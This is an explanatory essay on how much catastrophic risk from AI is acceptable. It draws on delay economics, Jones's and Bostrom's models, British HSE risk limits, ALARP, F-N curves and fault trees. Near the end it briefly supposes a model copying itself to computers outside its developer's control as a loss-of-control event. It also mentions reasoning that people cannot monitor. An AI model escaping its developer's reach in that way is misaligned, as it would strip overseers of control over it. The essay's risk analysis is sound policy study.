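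Others have asked for less sweeping rules. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. He would also immediately ban AI systems whose written reasoning people cannot monitor. The latter ban would do well on Steel's efficiency test, because developers could still build powerful models if they kept the reasoning readable.

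### The case against holding back

Opponents of restrictions point first to the benefits society would lose. Max More's proactionary principle, from the mid-2000s, reverses the Wingspread burden of proof by requiring anyone who wants to restrict a technology to justify the restriction and count missed opportunities among its harms. More argues partly that people learn how a technology fails mostly by using it, so a rule against using it until they understand it may prevent them from ever understanding it.

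The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a fuller version of this case in the 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing particular dangers before they occur, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers nobody foresaw. Anticipation works well when people know what is coming, but when they do not, they tend to spend heavily on protection against the wrong things. Wildavsky thought they would often do better to build up general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, and learn from small mistakes.

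In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply a similar idea to AI. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands or on training them to behave well. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. Against AI-assisted bioweapons, for example, resilience could mean detecting outbreaks sooner and producing vaccines faster, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

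Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. They criticise people who treat the status quo as a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, which would leave time to build defences.

Resilience works only if a disaster leaves someone to recover. Trial and error is a good way to make bridges safer because engineers can learn from a collapse and build again. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about attackers than about ordinary users, because a criminal group can use an AI system without the approval process that may take a hospital years.

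The value of delay depends heavily on how quickly AI advances. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If AI remains much weaker at such work than at tasks with checkable answers, institutions have longer to prepare. If that gap closes, they may have to build their defences quickly, and slower AI development would then help resilience.

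### The value of waiting for information

Waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who expects a project to turn out well. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to dam a valley. Planners can't undo the loss of a flooded valley, but if they wait, they can still build the dam later. If they will learn more about what the valley is worth in the meantime, keeping it has an extra value, which economists call option value.

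Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publishing is worth 100 if the model is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Waiting would reduce the benefit of a safe model from 100 to 90. If tests during the year would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer would publish only a safe one, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the developer learned nothing new during the year, waiting and then publishing would be worth 81 − 50 = 31, which is less than the value of publishing now. The option value is the difference between 81 and 31, which is 50.

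The tests do not have to be perfect. If they catch a dangerous model with probability q and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 31 + 50q, which is more than 40 as long as the tests catch more than 18% of dangerous models. The information has value only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

The potential loss also depends on whether a release can be reversed. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, the loss from a dangerous model might be 60 instead of 500. Releasing it now would then be worth 84, slightly more than waiting for perfect tests. This is a good reason to treat open weights more cautiously than a service that the developer can switch off. As Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman similarly found that it can be best to delay transformative technologies if their harms are partly irreversible.

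Option value can also be a reason not to delay, because delay can have irreversible effects. People may die while waiting for a cure, and a temporary pause may become a permanent ban.

### How much is a year's delay worth?

Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If success is worth V, catastrophe is worth zero, and society loses a share c of V by waiting, then the expected value is 0.90V for going ahead now and 0.91(1 − c)V for waiting. Waiting is better if c is less than 1 − 0.90/0.91, or about 1.1%. Different assumptions can change this limit substantially.

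| Assumption | Highest cost at which a year's delay pays, as a share of the value of success |
|---|---|
| Risk falls from 10% to 9% | 1.1% |
| Risk falls from 10% to 9.9% | 0.11% |
| Risk falls from 50% to 45% | 9.1% |
| Risk falls from 10% to 9%, and catastrophe is as bad as success is good | 2.2% |
| Risk falls from 10% to 9%, and the developer squares the chance of success, as in Buchak's example | 2.2% |
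| Risk rises from 10% to 11% | Delay never pays |

People dispute nearly every number in this calculation. The starting risk is uncertain, and how a year's delay would change it is even harder to know. Safety researchers could make real progress in that time, or they could lack access to the systems they need to study. The risk could rise if a careful developer waits and a careless one takes the lead.

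How much value a one-year delay loses depends on whose interests count and how far ahead people look. If they value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, the delay loses about 3% of the value of success, which is too much to justify waiting. At 1%, the delay is just worth it. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live over the next million years would see one lost year as about 0.0001% of the total and would readily accept the delay.

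### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. Another year is worthwhile if that chance, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is smaller than the growth rate. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A yearly risk of 1% is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. With a risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, so society should not start at all.

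As people become richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point society should stop running the AI. How soon depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should run the AI for 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, making people 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

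The result changes so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, death is 0, the present American standard of living is 6, and infinite consumption is only 7, so few people would risk their lives for the gain.

In a second model, Jones assumed a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for different benefits.

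| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters much more than becoming infinitely rich, because longer lives and extinction affect wellbeing in the same way. This matters for Gardiner's condition about gains, because rich societies may care fairly little about extra consumption but have good reason to care about living to 200 instead of 100. If γ is 2, a developer facing a 10% risk of extinction should hold back if its AI would only raise consumption, even if the risk fell to 9%, but should go ahead if the AI would also halve the death rate.

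Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91% in one of Jones's examples, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that result comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that longer lives make the population grow permanently faster. In Jones's simpler example without this effect, the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles their lifespan, and the acceptable risk is 50%.

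Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off and does not claim to settle whether society should stop. The models also leave out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause. Its first table of the best pauses contained a coding error, and corrected results from August 2025 show that pausing is best in some cases where the table had shown no pause. The error is a reason to be careful about basing policy on such models, even when their equations are right.

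### Lives lost while waiting

Bostrom, a philosopher, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The calculation counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching at once and never launching, launching increases average life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, x would have to be below about 33%.

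Considering only whether to launch superintelligence now or never makes speed look better than it is, so Bostrom also allows for delay. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months, or 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, or 11.3 with discounting. If it starts at 5%, the best choice is not to delay, with or without discounting. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress, because even a long wait achieves little.

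In Bostrom's model, launching at once is better than waiting if the risk would fall from 10% to 9% in a year. Waiting is better only while the risk is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, and k is about 0.105 when the risk falls by a tenth each year. These values put the threshold at about 19%.

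The figure of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be more than 200 million. Bostrom also gives the actual number of deaths as 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now, so it overstates how many would die during a short delay. With 0.76% in the formula, the limit drops from 19% to about 6%. It would then be best to wait nearly five years for the risk to fall from 10% to 6%, or somewhat less time, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

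In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One reason to resist the paper's conclusions is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. Another is that it counts only expected years of life, and the same calculation would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom presents the paper as a partial analysis and does not draw a particular policy from it.

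The more detailed versions of the model also support a kind of caution. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. If tests during the pause can give useful results, the developer should decide beforehand which results would lead it to launch and which would lead it to keep working, rather than fix a launch date.

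Society can also reduce the risk by spending money instead of delaying development. Jones's 2025 paper assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. With lives valued at $10 million each and no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income every year. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* also argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future.

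Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of national income, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. The best amount in the main example would also be zero if spending worked only a fifth as well.

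## How much risk do other dangerous industries accept?

Cost-benefit analysis can justify almost any risk if the gain is large enough, as some of Jones's and Bostrom's results show. Regulators of dangerous industries usually also want an upper limit on risk, and several have set a numerical one.

### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, divides risks into three regions. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives rough boundaries between them, expressed as a person's annual chance of dying from the activity.

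| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, apart from exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it regularly |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonable improvement is available |

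The upper limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. It protects people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a nuclear power station.

Risks in most British industries are far below the upper limits. In 1999/2000, about one in 21,000 construction workers died at work, as did one in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related work. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", partly because it based them on the activities that are hardest to control. Public concern can lead to action even when the average risk is tiny. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, but HSE still pursued landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

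The three regions combine different ideas about fairness and cost. In the top region, everyone has a right to some protection, whatever others would gain from the activity. In the middle region, costs and benefits matter more. HSE also expects the use of good current technology in all three, but would not apply that standard alone, since it could force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

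### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer can refuse a safeguard only by showing that the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Under ALARP, an employer may well have to adopt a safeguard that costs £2 for every £1 of benefit, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

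HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

For harder cases, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of it is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each death averted at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, so the benefit of preventing the deaths is:

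20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

The injuries add £2,599, for a total of £9,283. The sum is small because the plant has only a 1-in-4,000 chance of exploding during its lifetime. HSE then multiplies this benefit by a "disproportion factor". It considers a factor above ten unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

The choice of factor matters a great deal, but neither the courts nor HSE has a formula for it. As a rule of thumb, HSE inspectors use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for Britain's rail regulator and track operator, found a factor of 3 on some British railways, 3 to 8 at a Canadian one and as much as 100 at a British energy company. The company that runs the chemical plant would have to spend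 up to £28,000 with a factor of 3, and up to £930,000 with a factor of 100.

HSE also does not allow a company to use such a calculation to justify a risk in the top region or to avoid established good practice. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a safeguard's cost needs to be well above the calculated limit before the company rejects it. At the chemical plant, a £200,000 safeguard would cost only about twice the £93,000 limit, so the company would have a weak case for refusing it.

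### Nuclear reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals for reactors on the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, reactor accidents should cause at most one prompt death per two million people each year. These goals are set out in a policy statement, not a regulation, but they shaped the NRC's guidelines on when existing plants need new safeguards.

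Regulators also set targets for failures that could lead to deaths. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that a reactor's chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the French limit is ten times stricter. With 100 reactors, the American limit would allow about one damaged core a century.

The US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces this limit to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have about a 1-in-330,000 chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one about every 33 years.

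### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish scattered deaths from a disaster, and neither does multiplying likelihood by severity. Suppose two factories each have 1,000 neighbours, and each neighbour has a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of being killed by the factory. On average, one factory could kill one neighbour every century, and the other could kill all 1,000 at once every 100,000 years.

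Regulators use F-N curves to tell such cases apart. For each number of deaths N, an engineer plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the factory's curve has to stay below it.

HSE has proposed one point on such a line. It would treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the refineries and chemical works at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements.

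To extend the line to larger accidents, a regulator has to choose how steeply it falls. One way to write the line is F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^a, where a sets the slope. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, and if a is 2, it has to be 100 times rarer. Some regulators, notably in the Netherlands, have used the steeper slope.

| Deaths (N or more) | Highest yearly frequency if a = 1 | Highest yearly frequency if a = 2 |
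|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The usual reason for a steeper line is that people dread large accidents more. Arup quotes HSE's view that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A large accident can also overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and make the public lose trust in regulators. The objection is that each victim loses just as much in a small accident. A regulator that spends more per life on preventing disasters will save fewer lives overall with the same budget, unless disasters also do damage that the death count misses. Such damage is a good reason for a steeper line when a disaster could leave a society unable to recover.

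### Extending the line to a million deaths

For an event that kills a million people, the steeper slope gives a limit 20,000 times stricter than the shallower one. That limit is 1 in 2 trillion a year, a rate at which such an event would have had less than a 1% chance of happening since the universe began.

Regulators disagree widely even about much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 per year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion per year, which is 100,000 times stricter. Anyone who extrapolates from such limits to a million deaths has to choose which limit to start from, as well as how steeply the acceptable frequency falls as deaths increase.

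The Canvey Island figure may also be a poor starting point for AI. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The figure describes the risk politicians were willing to tolerate from one group of existing factories. HSE is stricter about new housing beside a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs much less than changing existing development.

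A strict limit could also lead to more deaths if the technology reduces other risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people, and an AI system would lower it to 0.99%. The system would remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit from the gentler slope. A regulator that looked only at the deaths the system might cause would reject it if that risk exceeded the limit, even if the system prevented many more deaths. HSE's approach to the top region partly accepts such losses, because it treats some protection as a right. That is easier to defend when the people protected are a factory's neighbours than when they would also be the victims of the pandemic.

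No accident record could show that a system met a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, and a calculated probability that small would be hard to trust. The extended line is still useful for comparison. If serious estimates put the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk would be 100,000 times the gentler limit, and no reasonable choice of slope would make it look like an ordinary industrial risk.

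### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues want developers to set risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer would first decide, for example, how much it may increase the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then map the steps by which a model could contribute to such an attack and estimate how capable the model could be before the risk exceeded the limit. That level of ability would become the capability threshold for stronger safeguards.

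For now, Koessler and colleagues would have developers base decisions mainly on the capability threshold, since abilities are easier to test. The risk threshold would still be useful, because without one a developer might unknowingly accept a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But a company can still get the answer it wants by lowering its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one assessor controls the result.

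Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared British government guidance with the AI developer Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which sorted models into levels with increasingly strong safeguards. Their paper, *Responsible Scaling*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on a survey of other industries, in which the maximum tolerable frequency of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They tentatively suggested choosing the trigger for Anthropic's fourth level from that range and setting the trigger for the third level 100 times lower.

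These figures apply to a model's risk before safeguards, whereas a factory has to meet its limit with safeguards in place. A model above the trigger would need stronger protection, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues also want developers to keep adding safeguards until the risk is below a limit set in advance. The ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, which is too wide to settle much by itself, but the range is more useful for checking a company's proposal. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach the fourth level when misuse of AI became as large a risk as all other misuse in the same field. Anderson-Samways and colleagues put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1% a year, so Anthropic's trigger would be 100 times the top of their range.

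They also object to defining a limit as a proportion of existing risk, because the existing risk is uncertain and a company could pick a convenient estimate. Koessler and colleagues add that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Both prefer to state the added risk directly, for example as 0.01 percentage points a year.

Any such number also needs a defined scope. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90 in a million. For AI, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could apply to one hazard, one developer or the whole industry. If ten developers were each allowed that much risk for each of four hazards, the total risk could reach 1 in 250 a year.

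More recent work has focused on methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe attempts to link capability thresholds to quantitative levels of risk and detailed scenarios of harm. They also warn that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, do not show up in tests of what a model can do.

### Who bears the risk, and who can accept it?

Workers at a chemical plant receive wages, and its neighbours may benefit from local jobs. Frontier AI could bring much broader benefits, but also much broader harm. Someone who has never used a model could die in a pandemic started with its help, while its developer and investors keep most of the profit. That person is more like the plant's neighbours than its workers, so the stricter limit used for neighbours is the natural one to apply.

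HSE's limit on individual risk is still much too weak for a risk that everyone shares. If AI had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk would be at HSE's upper limit for the public, but the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. At one in a million a year, the individual risk would be on the edge of "broadly acceptable", even though it would be a risk of human extinction. HSE's separate treatment of large accidents is therefore essential for AI.

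Some estimates of AI risk exceed even the limit for risk to an individual. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the lower median was 5%. If that were the chance of everyone dying over a whole century, each person's risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. The estimates are unreliable, but they would have to be several times too high for the true risk to be one that HSE might tolerate.

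In most dangerous industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan found that this was common in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation when they compared those industries for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves. Behrens and Özcan add that governments often set firm rules for other industries only after a disaster. The United States passed its dam safety act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

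The British framework grew out of a dispute about consent. Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector for the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, concluded in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE first published its individual limits in the document that followed.

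Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI. Their argument is strong because a company that sets its own limit gains from the risk it accepts on behalf of others. But a regulator might not be able to set limits alone, since developers know most about their models, while governments know more about potential attackers and weak points in society. A regulator would also need enough expertise to challenge a company's estimates. Until governments act, a published company limit would at least give outsiders something to criticise.

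Consent is harder to obtain across borders. Britain's Parliament could discuss Canvey Island because the people in danger lived in Britain. An American or Chinese regulator has no such authority to accept a risk for people in Kenya. An international agreement would help, and so might the panels of different affected groups that Ziosi and colleagues mention, but neither would give every person a veto. A rule that did so would also stop most technologies that cross borders, including aviation.

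### Does ALARP work when safeguards are new?

ALARP usually starts from established good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. Under HSE's procedure for new technology, a company should follow existing good practice as far as it applies, then consider what else could reduce the risk. It has to adopt any further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

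Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer £10 million a year. Using HSE's 2003 value for a death averted and a disproportion factor of ten, the developer should adopt it if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by at least 1 in 1,300. For an attack that kills a million, a reduction of 1 in 1.3 million would be enough. No one can measure such a small effect, but the burden of proof falls on the developer, who therefore can't refuse the safeguard because its effect is uncertain. Under this rule, the developer could have to pay for many safeguards that do nothing.

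ALARP could also be too lenient, because a developer might say that it had done everything practicable when the available safeguards were poor. HSE guards against this by placing an activity in the unacceptable region, and considering a ban, if it is so hard to control that nobody can be confident the safeguards would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, for this reason. Applied to AI, the rule would let developers keep using models with limited abilities but not a model whose dangers they could not reliably contain.

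Two of HSE's conventions would need more thought before being applied to AI. HSE expects companies to deal only with reasonably foreseeable hazards, which leaves out abilities that nobody expected a model to develop. HSE also counts only the costs that fall on the company. This makes sense for a factory that closes for repairs, but it would exclude the strongest argument against delaying AI. If a safeguard delayed a medical AI system by a year, the developer could count its own losses but not the deaths of patients the system might have helped.

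### Can extinction go on the same scale?

For an event that killed eight billion people, the gentler F-N line would allow a frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, so the limit would amount to a ban on any system that might plausibly cause extinction. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it directly, since the number comes from applying a judgement about Canvey Island far beyond its purpose.

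The number of deaths also leaves out much of what people fear about extinction. After any industrial accident, survivors can rebuild and change the rules, and later generations can still be born. HSE says there is no general agreement on how much weight to give irreversible effects on future generations. It also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". That position avoids false precision, but if delay also carries some risk of extinction, it would forbid both proceeding and delaying, which is Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle.

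A regulator could instead limit how often an earlier event may happen, as nuclear regulators do for damage to a reactor's core. For loss of control, the event might be a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's reach. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of such events is usually easier to estimate than that of the final harm, but that deciding how often to allow them is harder. The regulator would have to judge how likely an escaped model was to cause a catastrophe, with no past cases to learn from.

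## Can the risk from an AI system be calculated?

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can work out whether a system meets it. Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures whose odds they can estimate. Researchers have begun to do the same for AI, mostly for cybercrime, where they have some data. Their estimates are rough and can differ more than tenfold depending on who supplies the inputs, but can still help with some decisions.

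### Fault trees and event trees

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the steps that lead to it. They diagram these steps using fault trees, which work backward from the accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forward from a first mishap to what could happen next.

Suppose a reactor's cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply fails. Each pump fails one in every 100 times it has to start. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If the power supply also fails one time in 10,000, the cooling fails about two times in 10,000.

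This result depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. If a careless mechanic has disabled both on one occasion in 1,000, the cooling fails on about 12 occasions in 10,000, six times as often.

An event tree shows what could happen after the cooling fails, depending on whether the emergency system starts and whether the containment building holds. If the emergency system fails one time in 100 and the building then fails one time in ten, multiplying these by the original two in 10,000 gives a two in 10 million chance of a release of radioactive material.

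*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the non-profit SaferAI, the NRC wanted the study because regulators needed numbers to argue that meltdowns were very unlikely. They had long argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, but in 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers. One of the study's advisers wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

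The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979 and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

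Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on huge, sudden failures, but the study had traced most of the risk to minor faults like these. So the trees were useful even though the total was unreliable.

Engineers kept the method but took more care to report how uncertain their results were. For a 1990 study of five nuclear plants, the NRC set up formal panels of experts to fill gaps in the data. To build the trees, operators also had to write down assumptions that nobody had stated before, so critics could challenge each one.

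### A small tree for AI misuse

An event tree for AI misuse can be quite simple. Suppose some people try to use a model to carry out a deadly attack. The tree branches on whether the model can give them help that matters, whether its safeguards stop them, and whether the attack succeeds. The inputs below are made up, and each has a low, a middle and a high value.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
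| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance that the model could give useful help | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | 0.000016 | 0.01 | 6.25 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 0.0032 | 10 | 31,250 |

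With the middle values, one attack succeeds per century and the expected toll is ten deaths a year. Each high value is 25 times the low one, so multiplying all five makes the highest estimate almost 10 million times the lowest.

The five inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Analysts usually allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated, and each input follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. Then 90% of the results fall between about 0.3 and 370 deaths a year, still more than a thousandfold spread. The average is about 100 deaths, ten times the middle estimate, because a few combinations of high values raise it.

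A range this wide would be of little use to a regulator. The low case would meet the less strict of the two limits for large accidents in the previous section, but the middle case would exceed it by a factor of a thousand.

The errors may also be related. Someone who overrates AI will probably overestimate both how often the model helps and how often the attack then succeeds. Each probability also has to apply to the attackers who reach that step. Those who can defeat the safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so using an average success rate would understate the risk.

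A full tree would include attackers who succeed without the model. If 0.01% of the 100 attempts would succeed without it, that is about one attack per century, and the model roughly doubles this existing risk.

Some conclusions hold whatever the inputs are. If attackers do not change their behaviour, halving the failure rate of the safeguards halves the number of AI-assisted attacks in all three columns. A developer can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing the total risk.

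### From a risk limit to a safeguard target

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such calculations to decide how strong a developer's safeguards must be. The developer first sets its risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, a set of step-by-step scenarios with an estimate for each step.

The developer derives two kinds of measurement from the risk model. A key risk indicator, such as the AI model's score on a hacking test, tracks the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often testers get past the safeguards, tracks the strength of those safeguards. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. Koessler and colleagues also work back from a risk limit to a capability threshold, but Campos and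 colleagues add a measurable target for the safeguards.

Suppose the developer in the small tree tolerates one successful attack per 1,000 years. With the middle values for the other inputs, its safeguards must fail no more than 1% of the time. If its next model can give useful help in 50% of attempts instead of 10%, that limit falls to 0.2%. To be 95% confident that the safeguards meet the lower limit, testers would have to fail in about 1,500 attacks in a row, and the result would hold only if the testers were as skilled as real attackers.

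In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, must reach a particular level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must stop development until it can.

They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and the pressure to release is weaker at that stage. Developers would also monitor conditions outside the company. If criminals start using AI much more, for instance, the number of attempts can rise even though the model has not changed.

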